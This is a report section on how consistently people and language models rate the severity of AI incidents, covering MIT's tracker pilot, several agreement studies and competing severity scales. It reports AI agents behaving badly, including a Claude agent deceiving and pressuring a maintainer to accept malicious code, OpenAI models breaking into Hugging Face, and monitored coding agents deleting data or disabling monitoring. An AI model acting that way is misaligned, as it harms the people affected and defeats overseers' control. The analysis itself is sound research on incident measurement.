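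Several reports may describe the same event, and they don't always agree. Mylius traced some of the widest gaps between the model's ratings and a human's to sparse or inconsistent reports. An editor who doesn't notice that two reports cover the same event will count it twice. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates from 602 candidate records, leaving 487.

Conversely, one entry can cover many events. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most entries concerned a single person or a safety test, but a few described harm across a population of users.

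How an editor defines an incident's boundaries can change its severity rating even when nobody disputes the facts. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty components came into use, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. An editor could also record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

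Suppose, for simplicity, that 10,000 families each lost $20,000. If each family counts as an incident, the MIT grid gives 10,000 incidents at level 2, "minor". If the whole scandal counts as one incident, the loss is $200 million and the rating is level 4, "severe". Both ratings are correct under the scale. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice between these two ways of counting as an open problem in the field.

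## Do people and models agree when they rate the same AI incident?

The most direct evidence comes from a pilot study that MIT published in June 2026 to check the language models behind its incident tracker. Two experts rated the same ten incidents and agreed only weakly about severity, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. Several models agreed with the experts' joint ratings at least that well, and MIT concluded that models can approach the reliability of expert review. But the experts' reliability was low, and the comparison method favoured the models.

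### How the pilot worked

MIT picked one incident from each of the seven domains in its classification of AI risks, plus a second from each of the three domains most common in the AI Incident Database. Two reviewers with AI research backgrounds read the raw reports separately and filled in a survey. They followed the same criteria and instructions as the tracker's language models, and had to ignore any outside knowledge of the incidents. Each reviewer classified every incident under five taxonomies.

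| Taxonomy | What the rater decides | Ratings per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | how serious the harm was, for each of ten harm types | 100 |
| EU AI Act risk level | the regulatory tier, from minimal to unacceptable | 10 |
| Causal | where in the AI system's lifecycle the harm arose, and whether it was intentional | 30 |
| Domain | one of 7 broad categories of risk | 10 |
| Subdomain | one of 24 narrower categories | 10 |

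The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. MIT tested eight models against these labels. Four were Anthropic's: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which the tracker already used. The others were Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure its self-consistency.

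Before their discussion, the two reviewers' ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.31 for harm severity and 0.56 for EU AI Act risk level. MIT attributes the disagreement to incomplete reports, taxonomies that call for judgement, and differences in the reviewers' experience.

Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the human figure on severity by the widest margins, and Opus 4.6 also reached it. Every model was well above the human figure on the causal taxonomy. Most models came close to it on domain, and the models that fell short on subdomain did so by about one incident.

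Agreement was poor on the EU AI Act ratings, where four models (both of Google's, GPT 5.2 and Sonnet 4.6) had a negative weighted kappa, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two Google models, was among the best on the other ordered scale, which is a reason to test a model separately on every scale it will use.

MIT then revised the instructions for this taxonomy. It had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations of their ratings, especially where the ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human figure on every taxonomy.

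### How precise is the human figure?

The kappa of 0.31 rests on 100 pairs of ratings, but all of them come from ten incidents, and errors about one incident tend to occur together. A reviewer who overlooks a sentence about a victim's hospital stay may rate physical, psychological and financial harm too low all at once. Statisticians usually allow for such clustering by calculating an effective sample size:

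$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of ratings, $m$ the number per incident, and $\rho$ the correlation between errors within an incident. MIT does not estimate $\rho$. If it were 0.2, the 100 pairs would carry as much information as 36 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 would run from roughly 0 to 0.6. That range is consistent with anything from chance agreement to fairly good agreement between the two reviewers.

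The interval around 0.56 for the EU AI Act is wider still, from about 0 to almost 0.9, because it comes from only ten pairs. So the pilot can't show that people agree less on severity than on the regulatory tier, although the two figures look far apart.

The severity figure also pools ten harm types, most of which will not apply to a given incident. Two reviewers of a voice-cloning fraud, for example, will both give environmental damage the lowest rating, which raises measured agreement even though they have agreed only that this type of harm did not occur. Agreement on the severity of harms that did occur could be lower than 0.31.

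The pilot also provides little evidence about ratings at the top of the scale, because MIT chose the incidents by risk domain, not by severity. Ten incidents are unlikely to include many severe or catastrophic ones, yet a severity chart depends heavily on those. A sample drawn by severity could be used to check ratings like the suspicious 5s for financial loss in the tracker's June export.

Agreement was easier for the reviewers in some respects because they read the same reports, followed the same instructions and came from similar professional backgrounds. Reviewers from different professions, such as an injury lawyer and a software engineer, would probably agree less.

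### Did the models match the experts?

MIT compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with the consensus. This made it harder for the reviewers to show high agreement, because a consensus should contain less random error than one person's rating.

Classical test theory gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.31. A third reviewer, exactly as error-prone as they are, would correlate with the average of their ratings at

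$$\frac{0.31}{\sqrt{(1 + 0.31)/2}} = 0.38$$

If the discussion had removed all of the two reviewers' errors, the third reviewer's ratings would correlate with the consensus at √0.31 = 0.56. Weighted kappa would be a little lower, at about 0.37 and 0.47. A model could therefore score well above the human figure of 0.31 and still be no more reliable than one of the two reviewers.

MIT already has the ratings needed for a fairer comparison. Each reviewer rated every incident alone before the discussion, so each model's ratings could be compared with each reviewer's own. The model and the two reviewers would then be judged the same way. The alternative is to recruit a third expert and compare that person's ratings with the consensus too.

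The consensus may also be wrong, and labels can shift a lot on review. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checks a ranking of security risks by OWASP, a software security organisation, against incident data. The author first sorted incidents into categories without seeing the label that a group of models had agreed on, and disagreed with the models 75% of the time. In the final adjudication of 1,200 incidents, the author overruled the models on 553, or 46%. If the 75% applies to all 1,200, the author first rejected and later accepted the models' label on at least 347 incidents. The author blames ambiguous categories. Reviewers who settle a disagreement by talking can be swayed in the same way, sometimes by a colleague's confidence rather than a better argument.

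The success on the EU AI Act is also less reliable because MIT wrote the clarifications after studying errors on the ten incidents, then tested them on the same ten. Eight models and seven sets of instructions (the original and six revisions) gave up to 56 combinations to choose from, and the best of that many on such a small sample will owe something to luck. MIT recognises the problem and plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

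Even if a model equals one of the reviewers, its reliability would be only 0.31. An organisation would have to average the ratings of seven such raters, with independent errors, to exceed 0.75, Koo and Li's threshold for good reliability.

MIT's report describes the models as having "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but the baseline measures agreement, not accuracy. The tracker's website makes a similar claim, which will probably reassure visitors who don't know how little the two experts agreed. On the same page, though, MIT advises visitors to treat patterns in the data as indicative and to validate them through further analysis.

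MIT acknowledges that the pilot was small. It treats differences of one or two incidents between models as noise, and chose its preferred models by looking for patterns that held across taxonomies. Its planned validation study would include more incidents, and MIT notes that more reviewers per incident would make the consensus labels more reliable. A larger set of labelled incidents could also be used to train a model specifically for this work. MIT then intends to reclassify the whole database, which creates other problems for anyone tracking trends.

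### Does a consistent model rate well?

Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model in the pilot, giving the same classification on repeated runs 94% of the time, averaged over the five taxonomies. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%. In this small sample, however, the most consistent model was not the closest to the experts on severity. Haiku 4.5 was one of the three models that most clearly exceeded the human figure for severity, while Opus 4.6 was not.

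A model that rated every incident 1 would be perfectly consistent, but its ratings would be useless. Like percent agreement, a self-consistency percentage is inflated when most ratings are low. In the tracker's data, 78% of the ratings for direct financial loss are 1, so two runs that assigned ratings at random in that proportion would match at least 61% of the time (0.78²). A kappa between runs, calculated for severity alone, would be more informative than a percentage averaged over five taxonomies.

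High consistency also makes repeated ratings from one model less useful. If a model makes the same mistake on nearly every run, averaging seven runs won't remove it, whereas seven people would make partly different mistakes. Seven different models might help more, but only if their errors differ too.

Models seem to agree with one another more than people do. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three human annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a safety test set. The models, which all read the same written definitions, were unanimous more often than the annotators in all three categories of harm. Part of the reason is probably that the models followed the definitions more closely. In the 91 cases where most people disagreed with most models about the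 user's intent, the annotators had often filed the conversation under a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition, according to the paper. But models with similar training data may also share mistakes, and unanimity doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from correct ratings.

Consistency is valuable in a database. If one model rates every incident using the same instructions, the ratings will not shift when a strict editor replaces a lenient one. But this benefit lasts only while the model and the instructions stay the same.

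### Agreement on other incident labels

Several research groups have measured agreement on other facts about AI incidents, often with larger samples than MIT's.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, most from the OECD's monitor, for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 before discussing any disagreements. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, meaning how the system or the people around it failed. Krippendorff's usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat everything that depends on failure modes as provisional.

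The coders also set a "worst-case" flag when it could not be confirmed from the reports that the harm had fully materialised but a serious outcome was plausible. This flag is the closest label in the study to a judgement of potential severity, and it had the lowest agreement of any label, with a kappa of 0.58. Raters who must also decide how bad the worst case would have been have more chances to disagree than raters setting this two-value flag.

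One of their cases shows the difference between classifying a harm and rating its severity. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues class this as a loss of rights and freedoms, not a physical harm, because nobody was physically injured. Two coders who know that rule can easily agree on the category, but they still have to judge whether a wrongful detention at gunpoint is minor because it ended quickly or severe because a child could have died.

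#### Matching incidents to a question

Mengesha and colleagues tested whether people and Claude 3.5 Haiku agree on which database entries fit a precise monitoring question. Three people judged entries about injury or damage from autonomous vehicles, and four judged entries about chatbots and self-harm.

| Decision | Vehicles: people with each other | Vehicles: model with people | Chatbots: people with each other | Chatbots: model with people |
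|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the entry fit the whole question? | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Does it involve the right subject? | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Did the harm in question occur? | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

These kappas are averages over pairs of raters, and they compare the model with individual people, which MIT did not do. The model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other on the overall decision, but it did much worse on whether a vehicle incident had involved the harm in question. The overall figure alone doesn't show this weakness, which is in the part of the task closest to rating severity.

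Mengesha and colleagues call this a sanity check with negligible statistical power. The model and one person agreed perfectly on the chatbot question, and the researchers suspect that the model's labels had leaked to that person. They think a stronger test would need at least five raters per topic, a second model, a second run, and confidence intervals specified in advance. Their raters also scored the severity of each incident, but the published kappas cover only the matching decisions. Publishing those scores would usefully add to the thin evidence on severity.

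#### Responses and root causes

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied how companies, courts and regulators responded to incidents. They used GPT-5-mini to assign each incident up to five of 32 response labels, such as a regulatory order or a compensation payment. Two people then labelled 300 of the same records without seeing the model's choices or each other's. Agreement, measured by kappa pooled over the 32 labels, was 0.76 between the two people, 0.84 between the model and one of them, and 0.88 between the model and the other.

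The two people chose identical sets of labels for only 81 of the 300 records (27%), despite the high kappas. The model's set matched one person's for 145 records and the other's for 165. Agreement also varied greatly by label, falling to a kappa of 0.17 between the two people for "conflict of interest protections". A pooled figure can hide poor agreement in one category, so it would be useful to see MIT's 0.31 broken down by harm type.

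The annotators' task was easier than reading news reports because GPT-5-mini had already extracted a list of actions from each article, and both the people and the model labelled that list. The test therefore didn't measure disagreement about what the article meant or errors in the extraction. Popchanovska and colleagues had another model compare 375 extracted statements with the articles, and it judged 325 (87%) to be faithful. The MIT tracker also rates incidents from a structured summary, so testing only the rating step would miss errors in the summary.

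The highest agreement on more than a few incidents comes from a Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), which sorted 156 service failures into four root causes, such as infrastructure faults and crashes of the software that runs the models. Two raters first labelled about a fifth of the incidents using draft rules, then resolved their disagreements and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled all the incidents between them. A second, independent labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00), which corresponds to about two disagreements given the mix of causes in the data.

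Ranganathan and colleagues give no kappa from before the revision, so this result doesn't show whether revising the rulebook improved agreement, or by how much. One of their rules could also raise agreement without improving validity. If an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Any two people who follow this rule will agree, even if the first cause wasn't the main one.

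The study did not test agreement on severity, although Microsoft had given every incident a severity level. Its scale runs from 0 (most critical) to 4. Level 2.5 covers incidents that had the same impact as level 2 but were resolved during business hours, so part of the scale reflects when staff fixed the problem rather than how much harm it did.

In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 AI failures into six classes and agreed on all of them. With such a small sample, the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 83%.

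### Is severity harder to agree on than other labels?

| Label | Source | Incidents rated twice or more | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | MIT | 10 | 0.31 (weighted kappa) | at or above 0.31 for several models, against the consensus |
| EU AI Act risk level | MIT | 10 | 0.56 (weighted kappa) | below 0 for four of eight models at first |
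| Worst-case flag | Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 0.58 (kappa) | not tested |
| Failure mode | Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 0.67 (alpha) | not tested |
| Harm category | Jiao and colleagues | 150 | 0.73 (alpha) | not tested |
| Type of response | Popchanovska and colleagues | 300 | 0.76 (kappa) | 0.84 and 0.88 |
| Root cause | Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 | 0.89 (kappa) | not tested |

People agreed best on what had broken and on what someone did afterwards, which reports often state outright. They agreed less on what might have happened, and least on how bad the harm was. This pattern fits the general problem with rating severity, which requires weighing facts as well as finding them. The choice of statistic probably does not explain the gap, since weighted kappa usually makes agreement on an ordered scale look higher.

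But the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the label, and the severity figure, which matters most here, has the weakest evidence. Microsoft's engineers worked from internal logs and post-mortem reports on their own systems, while MIT's reviewers had mostly news stories. Jiao and colleagues double-coded their sample after developing the codebook in a pilot phase. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Bayerl and Paul, which found that training and the number of categories also affect agreement between annotators. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, so figures from different collections are only loosely comparable.

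A study could settle the question by having the same people rate both severity and simpler labels for the same incidents, using the same reports and with the same amount of training. The pilot has this design, but its ten incidents are far too few. If agreement were still lowest on severity in a sample of a few hundred incidents, the problem would be the scale or severity itself, and better reports alone would not fix it.

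### The CSET labels, and a claim without a source

A larger set of independent ratings may already exist. The AI Incident Database publishes individual CSET annotators' labels as separate sets, such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, which include each annotator's assessment of the level of tangible harm. The 214 incidents labelled by 2024 would make a sample about 20 times the size of MIT's.

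Neither page gives an agreement statistic, and it is unclear whether anyone has calculated one. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the data because it can be used when different pairs of annotators rate different incidents. An analyst would first need to check whether the separate labels were recorded before or after peer review, since annotators who corrected their labels in response to a reviewer would appear to agree more than they originally did. The result would measure agreement on whether harm occurred and how many people it killed or injured, not on overall severity.

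Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Harmonics* that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, but the paper they cite, by Paeth and colleagues, does not support this. That paper's abstract mentions severity as one of several matters on which incident reports leave uncertainty, and its text discusses variation between CSET's annotators in general. It does not report conflicting severity ratings by curators, or how often they disagreed about anything. The database's core records also have no severity field for curators to fill in.

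Vei and colleagues may still be right that raters would often disagree. The pilot also suggests this, but it included two reviewers at MIT and ten incidents, and is not a finding about the database's curators.

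## Would different organisations give the same incident the same severity?

Different organisations would usually not give the same incident the same severity. The two MIT reviewers disagreed even though they followed the same instructions, and different organisations don't share instructions. Some set a higher bar than others for the same kind of harm. Many rate something other than harm, such as how the AI system behaved, how hard it was to stop, or whether governments need to respond together. Two organisations can therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still publish ratings that seem to contradict each other.

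### Official definitions

Perset and Aranda's paper for the OECD separates AI incidents from AI hazards, grades both by seriousness, and adds a class for disasters.

| OECD class | What it takes |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | an event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
| AI incident | injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
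| Serious AI incident | a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment |
| AI disaster | a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

These classes do not form a single severity scale. A near miss at a chemical plant counts as a serious hazard, while a chatbot's mistake that costs a customer $50 counts as an incident. An analyst who numbered the classes from 1 to 5 would rank the $50 mistake as worse than the near miss.

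A hazard need not involve anything going wrong. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, describes a product launch. According to the entry, nobody had reported harm from the launch, but the model could hack well-protected systems. Under the OECD's definitions, the launch and a robot arm narrowly missing a worker are both hazards.

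The EU's AI Act has a single threshold instead of five classes. An event is a "serious incident" if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of the four outcomes listed at the start of this report, which include death and serious harm to property or the environment. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a study of how well reporting rules catch the incidents they target, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) conclude that all four require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. A near miss therefore doesn't usually count.

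The EU and the OECD define a serious incident in similar terms, but the OECD requires a serious violation of rights, while the EU includes any infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her age could be a serious incident for the EU and an ordinary one for the OECD.

Only some of the EU's incident reporting rules have practical force so far. Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably binds few companies yet. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission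 gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how those companies can meet the duty. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment. These deadlines are not a severity ranking, though they look like one. A power cut probably has a shorter deadline than a death because the authorities can still do something about the power cut.

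#### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that large developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or less if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

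- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to harm such as death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk

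Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been harmed. A single incident counts as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would fall below both thresholds.

Small changes in wording can shift this threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 partly to comply with SB 53, describes severe harm as including more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses. An employee who relied only on that sentence might not rate an accident with 60 serious injuries and no deaths as severe.

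California's definition is stricter than the EU's for some events and more inclusive for others, as three invented events show.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | serious incident | serious incident | not a critical safety incident, unless the developer had lost control of the model |
| Software wrongly cuts off benefits for 5,000 disabled people | incident or serious incident | serious incident if it infringed their rights | not a critical safety incident |
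| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and nobody suffers harm | hazard or serious hazard | not a serious incident | critical safety incident if it shows a greater catastrophic risk |

The organisations differ in more than strictness, because shifting a scale up or down would not make the columns of this table agree.

### Scales for loss of control

Some organisations focus on loss of control, where people can no longer reliably stop or correct an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), adapts a warning method from intelligence agencies. It lists seven behaviours that could signal a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. It also defines what it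 calls five warning levels, although they run from 0 to 5.

| IST level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | normal operation, none of the seven behaviours observed |
| 1 | behaviours seen only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | isolated incidents in production (real-world use), or several research findings that point to the same behaviour; still sporadic |
| 3 | several production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments or uses |
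| 4 | widespread production incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

Levels 2 and 3 depend partly on how many incidents have occurred, so a rater can't always choose between them from a single report. An incident rated Level 2 today could be part of a Level 3 pattern next month, even though the incident itself hasn't changed. This is necessary in a warning system, but it would be a flaw in a scale for rating the severity of individual incidents.

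Apollo Research, an organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, uses two axes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, placed 12 scenarios from the research literature on a graph. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. The graph led them to three degrees of loss of control:

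- A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events separates a Deviation from the other two, although Stix and colleagues caution that none of their boundaries is exact. Nearly every event in today's incident databases would be a Deviation, so the scale is unhelpful for sorting current incidents. Stix and colleagues designed it to help governments prepare for much worse ones.

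### How OpenAI rates its own models' behaviour

AI companies also assign severity levels internally. OpenAI describes one such scale in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 (a system card is a safety report that accompanies a model). The company uses a language model to monitor the coding agents its staff use, and rates the severity of misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4.

Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling a monitoring system, and uploading possibly sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor had triggered level 4 only in artificial tests of the monitor, and OpenAI had not seen GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the series, reach that level.

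Like METR's two axes, this scale measures conduct, and the size of the loss doesn't determine the level. An agent could be at Level 3 for deleting either an afternoon's unsaved work or a hospital's records without permission. A secret plan that the company stopped before it did any damage would be at Level 4.

OpenAI compared models by having each continue from the same points in past coding sessions in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol reached Level 3 more often than the older GPT-5.5, although such behaviour remained rare. In the later system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported about half as many high-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that flags at Levels 1 and 2 were almost equally common in the two models. How much better Astra looks therefore depends on which levels a reader counts.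 OpenAI also warns that the levels in the GPT-5.6 card are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

The word "critical" means different things in several of these schemes. In the first CSET labels it means many deaths. In California it can describe an incident in which nobody was hurt. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, uses "Critical" to rate a model's capabilities rather than anything it has done.

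The last of these meanings caused confusion after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes an expert who thought the models had met the "Critical" standard on a plain reading, but notes that the standard's vague language leaves room for dispute. OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had met the standard and said it was conducting a review. Even a clear answer would have shown only how capable the models were, not how much harm the break-in had caused.

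### Ten incidents and one set of rules

Gomez and colleagues put a set of rules to the test on real incidents. Their framework is for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response, and has eight criteria that a rater applies in order:

1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. The incident is not in an excluded field, such as military use.
3. The incident involves help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control. If so, the rater escalates it immediately, even without confirmed harm.
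4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones. If so, the rater assesses them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised type and reaches Level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale.
6. Containing the incident requires international coordination.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. The incident is a near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems or countries.

The outcome is "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard". The team ran ten incidents through these steps, then varied details such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer to find where the outcome would change.

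| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Claude Code for espionage | escalate | immediate trigger |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of real people | escalate | grouping, then severity |
| The AI-agent platform Moltbook exposes its database | alert | near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | escalate | grouping, then severity |
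| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer who rejected its work | alert | no immediate trigger or severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | discard | military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later carries out a school shooting | discard | AI not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign | escalate | grouping, spread across borders, irreversibility |
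| A Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data | escalate | grouping, spread across borders, irreversibility |

The three discarded cases show that a rating can depend heavily on decisions unrelated to severity. The school shooting was a grave event, but it was discarded because the AI system was only a possible means of detecting the danger. Another organisation might count the company's alleged failure to act as an AI incident and rate it near the top of its scale.

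The framework worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes. It worked least well for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control, and the reasons differed.

#### Why manipulation and psychological harm are hard to rate

Some harms build up from many small events. At the peak of the Grok incident, users were creating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. Raters also usually can't tell whether one conversation with a chatbot caused a person's breakdown. Grouping related events helps with both problems, but neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a working rule for it. EU rules do require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

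Psychological distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity also did not match the severity scale's descriptions. The Grok and chatbot cases each scored 3 in several categories, and the framework had no rule for combining those scores. MIT's incident tracker now has a separate type for psychological harm, which may solve part of this problem.

Gomez and colleagues' account of these two cases seems to conflict with their own rules. They report that both cases escalated at the severity step, which requires Level 4 or 5, but that neither reached Level 4 in any category. Applied literally, the rules would apparently give both an "alert" instead. The team's overall judgement may be right, since regulators treated the harm as severe, but another team following the same written rules could reach a different outcome.

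Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for ongoing harms that don't begin or end as a single event. For example, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If such harms trigger an escalation, the escalation never ends, and if they don't, nobody responds. The proposed solution is based on how banks track fraud losses and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would report an unusual rise in the rate of harm. It would first need an agreed definition of the harm and a reliable baseline, and most of the data currently belong to the companies.

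Severity also depends on who is harmed. A chatbot that encourages delusions is more dangerous to someone with psychosis than to someone who finds the conversation silly, but Gomez and colleagues found that existing scales do not adjust for this. Two raters could therefore disagree because one adjusted for the user's vulnerability without saying so.

#### Why loss of control is hard to rate

Loss of control presents the opposite problem, because the warning signs may be clear while the harm is small or absent. Nobody had identified the coding agent's operator or underlying model, so a rater couldn't tell whether the developer had lost control, which would trigger immediate escalation, or whether the operator had told the agent to act as it did. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the project, Gomez and Machado attribute the difficulty to poor definitions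 in fields where people do not yet understand how harm develops.

Legal thresholds that depend on confirmed harm make agreement on severity harder, because the developer often sees only the beginning of an incident. A company may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Public health has a precedent for acting earlier, since World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

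The test is limited evidence about agreement because it covered only ten incidents and the team that wrote the rules also applied them. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgements, but they did not have a second team rate the same incidents independently. Their study therefore shows where raters are likely to disagree, but not how often.

### One incident, eight scales

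The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) placed three recent sets of incidents at Level 2. In one of them, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a Claude agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving and pressuring its maintainer, who refused it. The UK institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

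IST's Level 2 is the only official rating in the table below. The others apply each organisation's published definitions to the same facts.

| Scale | Likely rating | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | hazard or serious hazard | nobody suffered recorded harm; the choice depends on how much damage the code could have done |
| EU AI Act | not a serious incident | no harm occurred |
| California SB 53 | not a critical safety incident | the agent deceived an outsider instead of its developer, and injured nobody |
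| Gomez and colleagues' framework | alert, or escalate | whether the developer had lost control |
| MIT scale, direct harm | 1 | no reported harm |
| IST | 2 | the agent acted on real systems, but such incidents remain sporadic |
| Apollo Research | Deviation at most | one person's refusal was enough to stop it |
| OpenAI | 3, or 4 | whether the deception was part of a broader plan |

The same event is at the bottom of MIT's scale for direct harm and at or near the top of OpenAI's scale. Neither rating is wrong, because MIT's scale measures what happened to people, while OpenAI's measures what the agent did.

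Even on one scale, a rater could defend several answers. IST's own Level 2 is reasonable, but its published definitions also support other levels:

- Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in controlled evaluations, and this agent was taking part in a test. IST's answer is that the agent acted on real systems outside it.
- Level 3 covers several production incidents with a consistent pattern. IST itself found a shared pattern in the incidents, which involved models from two companies.
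- Level 4 includes cases with three or more of the seven behaviours. IST identified exactly three here: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. Deceiving the maintainer could also count as strategic concealment.

The last disagreement arises because IST separates the four conditions for Level 4 with semicolons and does not state whether a case must meet one or all of them. The incident is a 4 if one condition is enough, but not if all four are necessary, because nobody measured any harm and such incidents were not widespread. Level 2 has a similar problem, because the original definition requires isolated production incidents *or* several research findings that point to the same behaviour, but the August commentary joins the two with "and". A short rule about how to read the lists would remove some of this disagreement without further facts about the incident.

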